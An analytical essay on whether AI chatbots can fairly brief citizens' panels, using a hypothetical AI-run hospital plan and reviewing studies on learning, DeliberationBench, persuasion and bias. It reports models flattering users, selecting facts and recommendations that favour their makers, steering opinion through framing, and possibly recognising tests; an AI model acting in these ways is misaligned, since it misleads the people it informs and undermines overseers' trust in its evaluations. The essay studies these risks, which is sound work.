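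People also spent 80% longer looking up a question of their own with BallotBot, about 44 seconds compared with 25. Ash and colleagues take this as a sign of engagement, and BallotBot users were indeed more likely to click on information about other measures (roughly 12% compared with 7%). But they were no more likely to find the answer to their own question, so some of the extra time may have been wasted.

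The chatbot had no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted. Likewise, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) reports that a chatbot taught people where parties stood without changing their opinions of those parties. People can gain knowledge without changing their opinions, so a panel's organisers would need to measure knowledge and opinion separately.

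### Who gains most

A chatbot could narrow the gap between well-informed and poorly informed members, or it could mostly help those who already know what to ask. The evidence is mixed and fairly limited.

Ash and colleagues asked people how much they would want to be paid to answer one more question, under rules that rewarded an honest reply. Among those who had seen their quiz score, BallotBot reduced the price from about 45 cents by 6 cents for people who had known little about the measure, and by 12 cents for people without a college education. It made no significant difference for better-informed or better-educated people, or for those who hadn't seen their score. The college result is based on 123 people, and it concerns how hard the task felt, so it doesn't show that less educated people learned more.

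*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) studied a chatbot that gives voting advice. People without a degree had nearly twice the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge as people with a master's degree or higher, and daily chatbot users had more than twice the odds of people who rarely or never used one. These gains were the participants' own impressions, and people who like chatbots may overestimate what they learned from one. Jaidka and Furniturewala warn in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* that chatbots can widen gender gaps in political knowledge.

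*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) concludes that people's engagement and their confidence in dealing with politics matter more for what they learn than the chatbot's explanations do. If so, a better model wouldn't help the member who types one question and gives up. A panel has an advantage over a website here, because it has set aside time and a facilitator can notice who isn't asking anything. In Turku every student had to write a question, which is a simple way to stop the confident members from asking all of them.

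### Questions that nobody thinks to ask

Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Townhall*, argue that a chatbot is a poor substitute for a shared briefing because it answers only the questions it gets. People don't know what they have failed to understand, and they often overestimate how well they understand something. A briefing can include an important fact even if nobody would have thought to ask about it.

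A shared briefing also gives the members something in common to discuss. If 100 residents learned about the hospital plan only by questioning a chatbot, one might arrive knowing about waiting times and another about staff cuts, and neither would know what the other had missed. But a briefing can't respond when a member doesn't understand it. Hausladen and colleagues therefore favour a briefing for everyone, followed by a chatbot for individual questions. Research on tutoring supports adding the chatbot, because students ask far more questions one to one than in a classroom.

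Their experiment tests only part of this argument. The 200 participants, most of them in the UK, considered a plan to redesign a street, with more trees and bike lanes and less parking. Everyone received a briefing and then talked to two chatbots, one for facts and one for reflection. The researchers randomised only the format of the briefing, which was either text with pictures or a narrated 360-degree video. Nobody had the briefing alone or the chatbots alone. BallotBot compares a document with a chatbot but doesn't test the two together, so the case for combining them still rests mostly on reasoning. Organisers could test it fairly easily by giving similar groups a briefing, a chatbot or both, and then checking what they knew about an important drawback that few people would think to ask about.

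The briefing left out the cost and the construction schedule because the official documents it was modelled on did too. Participants noticed, and apart from requests for an overview, they asked the factual chatbot most often about funding, including whether taxes would rise. The chatbot could answer because the researchers had seen the same questions in pilot runs and had given it the information.

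So people can spot a gap when they know what should fill it, and everyone knows that roadworks cost money. Residents judging the hospital plan would surely ask about cost, waiting times and whom to complain to. They would be less likely to ask the questions that occur to people who have seen such systems fail, such as whether a software update could change the order in which patients are treated without anyone approving it. Few would ask whether the hospitals could return to human triage in year 12, once the nurses who used to do it had retired.

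A vivid briefing might even make gaps harder to notice. People who watched the video wrote more about what they remembered than the text group did (22 words compared with 16) and recalled more of the figures correctly. About 54% of their questions were about topics in the briefing, compared with 45% in the text group, though this difference could be due to chance. Hausladen and colleagues see it as a sign that the video gave people a solid basis for questions. But a panel also needs members to ask about what the briefing doesn't cover. In the part about trees, video viewers were less likely to mention the lost parking, although both groups received the same facts. The experiment can't show whether this would affect a decision, since at least 95% of each group approved the redesign.

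Questions that the chatbot can't answer can help to show what information is missing. In 11% of its interactions, BallotBot replied that it had no relevant information. A panel's organisers could collect the unanswered questions and take them to experts who don't work for the planner. Hausladen and colleagues suggest testing the briefing and the chatbot on ordinary people before the real event. In their case, this would have revealed the missing costs. AI might also help members to think of questions. *Supporting Citizens’ Assemblies with AI Tools*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a Finnish pilot in early 2025 that tried this, among other uses of AI, in a citizens' assembly on energy consumption. However, whoever chooses which questions to suggest can steer the panel, so the suggestions shouldn't all come from the planner's system.

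### Facts about a plan and forecasts of life under it

Luettgau and colleagues knew which of their statements were true. Ash and colleagues asked questions such as what share of Californians live in places that already have rent control, and took the correct answers from the voter guide. They couldn't have asked what rents would be in 2040 if the measure passed, because no one knows the answer.

Questions about the hospital plan divide in the same way. Some have answers in the document, such as which decisions the AI would make in year nine. An independent reviewer could work out the answers to others, such as whether a promised cut in waiting times comes from a trial in a real hospital or only from the planner's model. But nobody can check a forecast of whether patients would be better off, and if the panel rejects the plan, nobody will ever learn whether the forecast was right.

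The results on learning apply reasonably well to the first kind of question. A chatbot that answers from a long plan would probably help members find details in it, and current models should do this better than the one behind BallotBot. The results provide much less evidence about the second kind of question, and almost none about forecasts.

Using a quiz anyway could do harm. Suppose the plan predicts an average wait of nine days by year nine, and the quiz marks "nine days" as correct. One briefer gives only that figure. Another explains that it depends on hiring 400 technicians and that the wait could range from five to thirty days. Members who heard the first briefer would probably score higher, even though they understand the prospect less well. If developers then tuned their briefers to raise quiz scores, they would be training them to leave out the uncertainty.

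Organisers could test learning better by asking members what a forecast depends on, what range of outcomes is plausible and where the experts disagree. An independent group would have to write the marking scheme, since the planner may not have listed every assumption. Organisers could also try the briefer on an old plan whose results are now known, and compare what people expected after the briefing with what happened. The plan would have to be obscure, because the model's training data might include the results of a well-known one. Even a good result would only partly apply to plans for hospitals unlike any that have existed.

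All of these measure what people understand. Researchers can also measure how opinions change, which doesn't require an answer key. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes a benchmark called DeliberationBench, which compares a chatbot's influence on its users with that of a deliberative poll on the same topic.

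## DeliberationBench: does a chatbot move opinion as a deliberative poll does?

A briefer that moves opinion isn't necessarily manipulating anyone, since people who learn something new about a plan may have good reason to change their minds. But good influence is hard to tell from bad when people disagree about the right answer. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't need a right answer. It checks whether a chatbot moves opinion as a deliberative poll does, because people who disagree about a policy may still agree on a fair way to think it over.

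The DeliberationBench paper raises the concern that a chatbot's political influence could favour one side, have little to do with the truth, or bypass people's own judgment. It argues that deliberative polls largely avoid these problems, because participants hear from rival experts and talk to people who disagree with them.

This reasoning assumes that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of new information, reflection and discussion. The three researchers state this assumption in a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, which helped fund the work. *Beyond Polarization* offers some support, based on 6,232 statements by participants in a 2021 online deliberation at US colleges. The more a group's statements favoured a proposal, the further its members moved towards it, and this link was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes. But people who had said nothing on a proposal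 also moved with their group. They may have found the arguments convincing or wanted to fit in.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four deliberative polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran between 2019 and 2023. Three of the polls covered American politics, including taxes, benefits, voting rules and climate policy. One of these, the 2021 climate poll, used Stanford's automated moderator.

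The fourth was a 2023 forum on how chatbots should behave, which the lab ran with Meta. It had 1,545 participants in four countries, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024), and the benchmark uses the answers of 393 Americans among them. This forum supplied six of the 12 topics and 36 of the 65 proposals, so more than half of the proposals on which chatbots briefed people were about rules for chatbots. One would let informed users treat chatbots in any way they like, including as romantic partners. Another would let chatbots draw on a user's past conversations without telling the user.

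The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and gave each of them one topic. Participants rated the proposals on that topic from 0 to 10, talked to a chatbot, and rated the proposals again. The chatbot was one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. All six date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

About three quarters of participants discussed their topic, in conversations that lasted ten minutes on average. The researchers told the models only to keep their name and maker secret. They gave the models no briefing document and no instruction to persuade or to be balanced. Participants could edit a ready-made opening message that asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner.

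The remaining quarter, the control group, talked to a chatbot about travel. This was a sensible choice for the topics about chatbots, because talking to a chatbot about anything might change what people think of them.

### How closely the changes matched

About 44% of participants who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views, on both the political and the chatbot questions. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 points on the chatbot questions.

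These figures ignore direction. If one person goes from 6 to 7 and another from 7 to 6, the average movement is one point, although overall support hasn't changed. The figures also include the small changes people make when they answer the same question twice. Hewitt and colleagues found that the conversations moved views significantly more than conversations about travel did, but less than conversations in earlier research where models were told to persuade.

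DeliberationBench compares the chatbot conversations with deliberative polls using the change in average support for each proposal, so opposite movements cancel out. Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more support after the chatbot conversations. If there were no association, a match at least this close would occur about 2% of the time for the political questions (p = 0.02) and 1% for the chatbot questions (p = 0.01).

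The travel group showed no significant association for either set (p = 0.46 and 0.26). The researchers conclude that discussing the topic caused the match. They are probably right, but the travel group was only a third as large as the discussion group, which made its averages about 1.7 times as uncertain and a real association harder to detect. A direct test of whether the two groups' associations differed would be more convincing.

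The associations also held within each political party and among people who started out with similar opinions. Random error in the polls and the experiment would tend to weaken the measured associations, so the true ones may be stronger.

Ten minutes with a chatbot moved average opinion in somewhat the same way as a much longer event with experts and other citizens, which is encouraging. The result is at least evidence that these models did not generally push people the opposite way.

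### What a correlation can miss

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Suppose the region tests an AI briefer on three parts of the hospital plan and compares the changes in average support with those in a deliberative poll:

| Part of the plan | Change in the poll | Change with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| AI schedules beds and staff | +0.6 | +1.2 |
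| AI makes most diagnoses | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| AI decides who is treated first | −0.6 | 0.0 |

The correlation is 1.0 because the chatbot's figure is always 0.6 points higher than the poll's. But on every part of the plan, the chatbot left people more favourable to AI than the poll did. In the poll, people grew more sceptical about letting AI decide who is treated first, but with the chatbot they didn't. An organiser who looked only at the correlation would miss this, so the test should also report the average gap between the two columns.

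The wording of the chatbot proposals partly protects against this problem. Some proposals would give chatbots more freedom and others would restrict them, so a chatbot that made people more permissive would raise support for the first kind and lower it for the second. That would weaken the correlation unless the human panel had moved the same way.

MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* reports that participants in the 2023 forum became more receptive to chatbots the more they discussed them. Hewitt and colleagues are especially concerned about divergences from the polls that benefit a model's maker, but on these topics a chatbot could match the poll and still move people in a direction that suits its maker. Meta co-organised the forum and makes Llama, one of the models in the experiment.

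The same average shift in opinion can also come from different changes in individual people. A panel might raise support for the hospital plan by winning over a few opponents, while a chatbot might produce the same increase by making supporters more enthusiastic. The researchers acknowledge in their guest post that a chatbot could also move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model gives people true beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly.

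The deliberative poll is also an imperfect standard. Somebody chose the facts and arguments in its briefing materials, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, and no one can make that choice neutrally. Another random sample of people might also have changed their minds differently. Opinions shifted similarly in all three settings of the Finnish trial, which is reassuring, but all three used the same briefing and experts. A fairer test of consistency would have two independent teams write briefings on the same question.

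For reasons like these, Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match deliberative polls, and they don't consider a correlation of 1.0 ideal. A chatbot might do better than a poll, for example by supplying an important fact that the poll's briefing left out. They treat a zero or negative correlation as a cause for concern and would investigate large differences one at a time. This is a reasonable way to use the benchmark, but it depends heavily on the investigator's judgment. If the hospital planner's system moved people towards approval and a human panel moved the other way, the planner could always say that the system had informed people better.

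### Six models that may share a lean

Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between the six models in how they affected opinion. The models did seem to differ on one of the 12 topics, US emissions targets (p = 0.01), but with 12 tests a result like that can easily occur by chance.

Each model discussed each topic with about 43 people, so the experiment could detect only fairly large differences between models on any one topic. By a rough calculation from the average movements, it could reliably detect a gap between two models of 0.7 points or more on a single political proposal, and of about one point or more on a chatbot proposal. Those gaps are nearly as large as the typical movement. The finding that the models moved people by similar amounts overall is more secure, because each model had about 500 conversations across all topics.

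People's ratings of the models differed much more. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 significantly lower marks than the others on most measures. A panel's organisers therefore shouldn't rely on members' satisfaction to judge how much a briefer has influenced those members.

The researchers call the similarity between models encouraging, and it does suggest that different companies' models didn't influence people very differently. But the models could also share a political lean. *IssueBench* (2025), which measures the positions models take when they help people write, compared several models with American voters on 20 issues. Every model was closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the 20 issues.

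*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes similar results from a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models. On 18 of 30 political questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. But the perceived lean was four times as large for OpenAI's models as for Google's, which people on average saw as close to neutral.

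A slant in what a model writes can shift readers' opinions, though it doesn't always. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o, a now retired OpenAI model, about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Even when the model was given no position to defend, it moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough" on an 11-point scale, compared with people who only recorded their own views. This result comes from one model and one topic, and Frantzi and colleagues note that widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far may simply be scarcer.

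A shared lean towards climate action could produce part of the match with the deliberative polls. Twelve of the 29 political proposals are about climate and energy, and participants in the 2021 climate poll mostly moved towards doing more about climate change. A model that favoured climate action for any reason would tend to move people the same way. But the arguments for climate action may also be strong enough to persuade people in both settings. The association alone can't distinguish these explanations.

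It would help to look at proposals where deliberation moved people against the models' usual lean. New nuclear plants might be one, because Democrats became more favourable to them in the 2021 poll. If chatbots also moved Democrats in favour of new plants, a general left-wing lean would be a less likely explanation. Repeating the analysis without the climate proposals would be another simple check.

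The similarity may not last either. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined six models on issues from the 2026 Swedish election and found that their tendencies varied in strength. ChatGPT, for example, gave mostly neutral or ambivalent responses on 77 of 107 political propositions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), based on 7,500 artificial conversations, concludes that each system has its own political alignment, which can change between versions.

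### Why opinions spread out

The chatbot conversations increased disagreement, while the original polls had reduced it. Hewitt and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of opinion, which is larger when people's answers lie further from the average. It rose by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions after the conversations, but had fallen by 0.13 in the polls.

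The rise was statistically significant by itself (p < 0.01), but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07). So chatbots may widen disagreement slightly, but the experiment doesn't establish that they do. In an analysis they hadn't planned, the researchers also looked at the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican. The polls had reduced this gap by 0.31 points, while the chatbots left it almost unchanged (+0.03).

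The claim that deliberation narrows disagreement also needs qualifying. *Beyond Polarization* reports that in the 2023 forum, across all four countries, the variance of opinion (the square of the standard deviation) typically fell by 9.3% among people who deliberated and by 5.8% among people who only filled in the two surveys. In a larger forum the year before, it fell more in the survey-only group (6.8%) than among the deliberators (4.0%). *Beyond Polarization* also cites a review of 80 papers, in about half of which deliberation increased polarisation and in about half of which it reduced it.

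Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have increased the spread through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a chatbot agrees with both a supporter and an opponent of the hospital plan, the two may end up further apart. Members of a panel are more likely to meet someone who disagrees with them. The researchers did not test this explanation.

Other experiments give it mixed support. Models do flatter people more than humans do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and certain, while chatbots that challenged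 people had the opposite effect. The cause seemed to be a one-sided choice of facts, not the flattery. People also thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

But ordinary sycophancy may be too weak to outweigh the information in a chatbot's answers. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the model was measurably sycophantic. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect. So sycophancy could explain why chatbots narrow disagreement less than they otherwise would, but not why they would widen it.

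Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and opinion change, but their data can't rule one out. They judged the model sycophantic in all but about 40 of 452 conversations, which left few non-sycophantic ones for comparison. The margin of error is about plus or minus half a point, larger than the 0.37-point shift that the model produced when it had no position to defend. Users did tend to find the chatbot more persuasive and agreeable when it was sycophantic, which is another reason not to judge a briefer by its users' impressions.

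Chatbot users' opinions could also spread out for a simpler reason than flattery. Members of a panel share a briefing and hear many of the same arguments, while people who talk to a chatbot alone each take the conversation somewhere different. An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot instructed to raise the best case against their view, or a chatbot required to cover the same fixed set of arguments with everyone.

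### A plan that no panel has judged

DeliberationBench needs a deliberative poll on the same questions, and no such poll exists for a new plan. Poll results also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and they expect questions about AI to go out of date quickly. They say the benchmark will need a steady supply of new polls.

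A few newer forums deal with AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes a forum on AI agents that Stanford and Meta held in October 2024. They held another in November 2025 on AI wearables such as smart glasses. The lab's US report on that forum (2026) covers participants' views on AI wearables ten years from now and compares participants with a control group. Researchers could use data like these to test whether chatbots move people's opinions about the future as deliberation does, though views on smart glasses are a poor guide to views on AI-run hospitals.

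Simulating the panel would be cheaper, but the evidence is discouraging. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave five language models the profiles of people from the 2019 poll on American politics, one of the polls in DeliberationBench. GPT-5.1 and Gemini simulated 526 of these people, and Claude, Llama and DeepSeek simulated 100 each. The models answered the survey as these people before and after reading briefing material, and none changed its answers as the real participants had.

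The failures were clearest on five questions about the opposing party. The real participants became less hostile by only 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the people simulated by GPT-5.1 became more hostile by 0.50 points. Hostility fell five to seven times as much among the people simulated by Gemini, Claude and Llama as among the real participants, and it hardly changed among those simulated by DeepSeek. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, the people simulated by GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the change in the real participants.

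The comparison isn't quite fair, because the real participants also had group discussions and sessions with experts. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, moving in the opposite direction from people on only 12 of 47. But Jang and colleagues' simulation of the South Korean nuclear panel also got the final majority wrong, even though it included a much newer model. Wali and Tayyab advise running a small real deliberative poll first and checking any simulation against it.

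Hewitt and colleagues propose a more limited use. They want to simulate the people who talk to a chatbot, check the simulation against their experimental data, and use it to screen each new model. An unusual result would trigger an experiment with real people. This could save a lot of money, but if the simulation missed a harmful change, it would not trigger the experiment that might reveal it.

The region would therefore need to run a real deliberative poll on the hospital plan, with human briefers. It could randomly assign other residents to discuss either the plan with the AI briefer or something unrelated. All three groups would answer the same questions before and after.

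The region would also have to split the plan into many separate proposals, because the benchmark compares changes across proposals. With 12 proposals, the correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and with 30, about 0.36. The actual thresholds would be higher, because opinions on different parts of one plan tend to move together and so provide less independent evidence.

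By then the region would already know what a group of informed residents thought of the plan, but testing the chatbot would still be useful if the region then wanted it to brief the thousands of residents who weren't on the panel. The region could also hold a small deliberative poll first and use the results to decide whether the chatbot was fit to brief the main panel. If the planner substantially revised the plan in between, the region would have to repeat at least part of the test.

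A close match could still hide an error. Suppose the planner's own system informed both the human briefers and the chatbot about the plan, and gave them the same optimistic estimate of how easily the hospitals could return to human control. Both groups of residents would probably become more favourable to the plan, and the benchmark would not reveal the error. To detect it, the region would need human briefers who had checked the estimate themselves.

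## How a briefer can steer a verdict, and whose interests it may serve

A false estimate is only one way for a briefing to mislead, and probably the easiest to catch. A briefer can also steer a panel with statements that are all true. In the hospital case, the main means of steering might look like this:

| Means of steering | Example from a hospital briefing |
|---|---|
| Selection of facts | Mentioning the shorter waits but not the clinic that would close |
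| Order | Leaving the clinic until the end, or until a resident asks |
| Framing | Describing the same change as "solving the nurse shortage" or "cutting nursing jobs" |
| False claims | Saying that a real hospital has tested the waiting times, when they come from the planner's model |
| Options offered | Presenting the choice as this plan or today's queues |
| Rapport | Praising a resident's questions and asking after her sick mother |

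Only the false claim would fail a fact-check.

### Choosing five facts out of ten

Suppose the plan has ten equally weighty consequences, six good and four bad, and the briefing has room for five. A proportional briefing lists three good and two bad, so 60% of what residents hear is good, as in the plan itself. A slanted briefing lists four good and one bad, so 80% is good. Both briefings contain only true statements. A resident who wants at least 70% of a plan's consequences to be good would reject this plan after the proportional briefing and approve it after the slanted one.

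Counting the good and bad points in a single briefing wouldn't prove a slant. If a briefer picked five consequences at random from six good and four bad ones, 66 of the 252 possible selections, or 26%, would include at least four good ones. Only a pattern over many briefings would reveal a slanted briefer. A proportional briefing, with three good consequences and two bad, can mislead too, because half of the possible ones leave out any given drawback, such as the difficulty of returning to human control. Real consequences also differ in importance, and a briefer that ranks the closure of one clinic as minor may leave it out in good faith.

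*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model selected facts in a way that suited its maker. A user asked for research papers to help decide whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one, and the researchers varied only the names of the two companies. One relevant paper argues that employees can make a dull job more meaningful by reshaping it. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 cited that paper in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also favoured leaving slightly more when the offer came from Anthropic (60 compared with 53 on a 100-point scale, as scored by another model). A user who saw only one answer couldn't have noticed either difference.

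### Framing the facts and limiting the options

A briefer can also sway people by presenting the same facts differently. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people in the United States discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and gave the same accurate budget facts. One was neutral, one favoured increases, and one favoured cuts, partly by stressing what the money could do for schools and healthcare. People who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts wanted less defence spending than the neutral group, and those who talked to the one that favoured increases wanted more.

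A third of conservatives went against the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals went against the one that favoured increases. The study is small and exploratory, and its results leave out 178 of the 514 people recruited, including those who didn't finish. Stressing schools and healthcare arguably involves choosing facts as well as framing them, so the experiment doesn't separate choice of facts from framing as cleanly as the researchers suggest.

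With a chatbot, the order in which information is presented tends to determine what gets left out. A printed briefing that puts the clinic on its last page still includes it, but a chatbot that brings up the clinic only if someone asks may never mention it.

A briefer can also steer a verdict by which options it mentions. If a resident asks what else could shorten the queues, the answer might include hiring more nurses or list only other uses of AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked for recommendations in several fields repeatedly ranked AI first. For a panel on AI-run hospitals, this bias could matter more than one favoring a single company, because a competitor's model may share it.

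### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of what makes a chatbot persuasive is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 models, which had instructions to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation, and measured how much various changes to the model added to the effect:

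| Change to the model | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A reward model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
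| Information about the individual participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the difference probably comes from OpenAI's later training. Conversing with a chatbot was also 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by a model from the same family. A month later, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The most persuasive models were generally those that made the most checkable claims. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate, but instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence cut its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

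This is awkward for a panel, because a briefer is supposed to provide plenty of relevant facts. The newer GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use evidence, and conversations in the study averaged nine minutes. No resident could check that many claims in that time, and removing the false ones might not make the conversation any less persuasive.

The best way to persuade also depends on the model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people, using two issues, the minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. On college fees, the chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. Claude models persuaded people most and Grok least.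 Telling the models to use information made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11.

Chen and colleagues also had a model rate the style of 4,790 conversations. People's views shifted less when the chatbot acknowledged uncertainty or trade-offs, and less still when it argued with them. This is a correlation, and a chatbot may argue more with people who resist it. But it suggests that a developer who tuned a briefer to win approval would end up with one that hedges less, even though an honest account of the hospitals in year nine needs a lot of hedging.

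AI persuasion is much weaker in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by one openly persuasive conversation. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered it.

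That is reassuring about ordinary chatbots, but a panel's organisers choose the topic and ask everyone to discuss it. In a smaller test closer to a briefing, the same study's researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to be balanced or to present a more positive view. The positive version moved opinions 0.17 standard deviations further, and the difference was still 0.10 three weeks later. If opinions on the hospital plan followed a bell curve and the panel were evenly split, a shift of 0.17 would change about 7 votes out of 100.

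Rapport seems to add less to a chatbot's persuasiveness than many people fear. As the table of changes shows, telling a model about the participant made little difference. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people considered controversial topics, most by debating with a chatbot. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbots' stances shifted towards theirs. Personalising the chatbot increased both shifts. In the basic income study, participants had used the chatbot for four weeks before it began to argue, and those who trusted it were not significantly easier to persuade. But none of these chatbots was the main source of information on an unfamiliar plan, and rapport might have more influence when a chatbot has that role.

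### Tests of whether models favour their makers

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the model which side to argue for. A briefer would normally have no such instruction, but models can move opinion without one. A panel therefore needs to know which way its briefer leans by default, especially whether it favours the company that made it.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, showed 21 models from seven AI companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They asked about the stories in 25 ways, such as whether a story was correct or how it reflected on the company, and had other models score how favourable the answers were. Every model discussed every story, so the researchers could allow for some models giving more favourable answers in general and some stories being less damaging.

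Models from four of the companies were more lenient towards their own maker. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (complete favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no significant favouritism. The effects are too small to notice in one conversation. For all four companies, the newest model showed the least favouritism. This could be real progress, or newer models could be better at recognising a test.

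Forecasts matter more to the hospital panel than news stories do. In another test by Betley and colleagues, a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against its own maker, Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the comparison may make Claude look worse than its competitors. Still, a planner's system could bias a forecast of waiting times in the same way, and nobody could check the forecast for years.

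The largest effects are in choices between products. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* tested two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When a program needed to call an AI model, Claude Code chose Anthropic's tools over 80% of the time and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When asked to set up a system for judging matters such as election certification or contract disputes, each agent almost always appointed its own company's model as the judge. But neither agent clearly favoured code labelled as its own company's. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) compared models' rankings of AI products with the products' benchmark scores. Models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions too high, and OpenAI's models favoured their own company's products the most.

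The companies don't rank consistently across these experiments. OpenAI's models showed no bias in the bubble forecasts but the most bias in the product rankings. Organisers therefore can't use a single ranking to choose a safe supplier, and would have to test a briefer on questions like the ones their panel will ask. None of these experiments had a model explain its maker's plan to people who were about to vote on it.

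A briefer may also serve political interests. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's model favoured China, although it also rated some Western leaders highly. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* adds that a partisan answer may harm a company more under one country's rules than under another's, so developers have different reasons to avoid or allow one.

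### Training, instructions or the model's own aims

A slant can come from the operator's instructions, from training or, more speculatively, from aims the model has developed itself. Organisers can read the instructions, but they can find a slant from the other two sources only by testing the model.

Two examples from 2025 involve Grok. Finke and Casper recount that xAI's head of engineering said a change to Grok's instructions had directed it to avoid sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May of that year, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, a slant crude enough to spot easily. Velez and colleagues cite this episode to illustrate the fear that companies could steer users by altering a model's instructions or training.

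The software around a model can also slant its choices without an explicit instruction. When the researchers told Claude Code that OpenAI's tools were better for a task, it still chose Anthropic's 88% of the time. The same model without the Claude Code software did so 16% of the time. Free Systems attributes the difference to the software's description of Anthropic's tools, which contains no instruction to prefer them.

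The name a model is given can bias its judgments. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o rated a job candidate who praised GPT higher than one who praised Gemini. When the researchers told it that it was Gemini, the preference reversed. A briefer that carries the planner's brand name might therefore favour the planner, whichever company trained the model.

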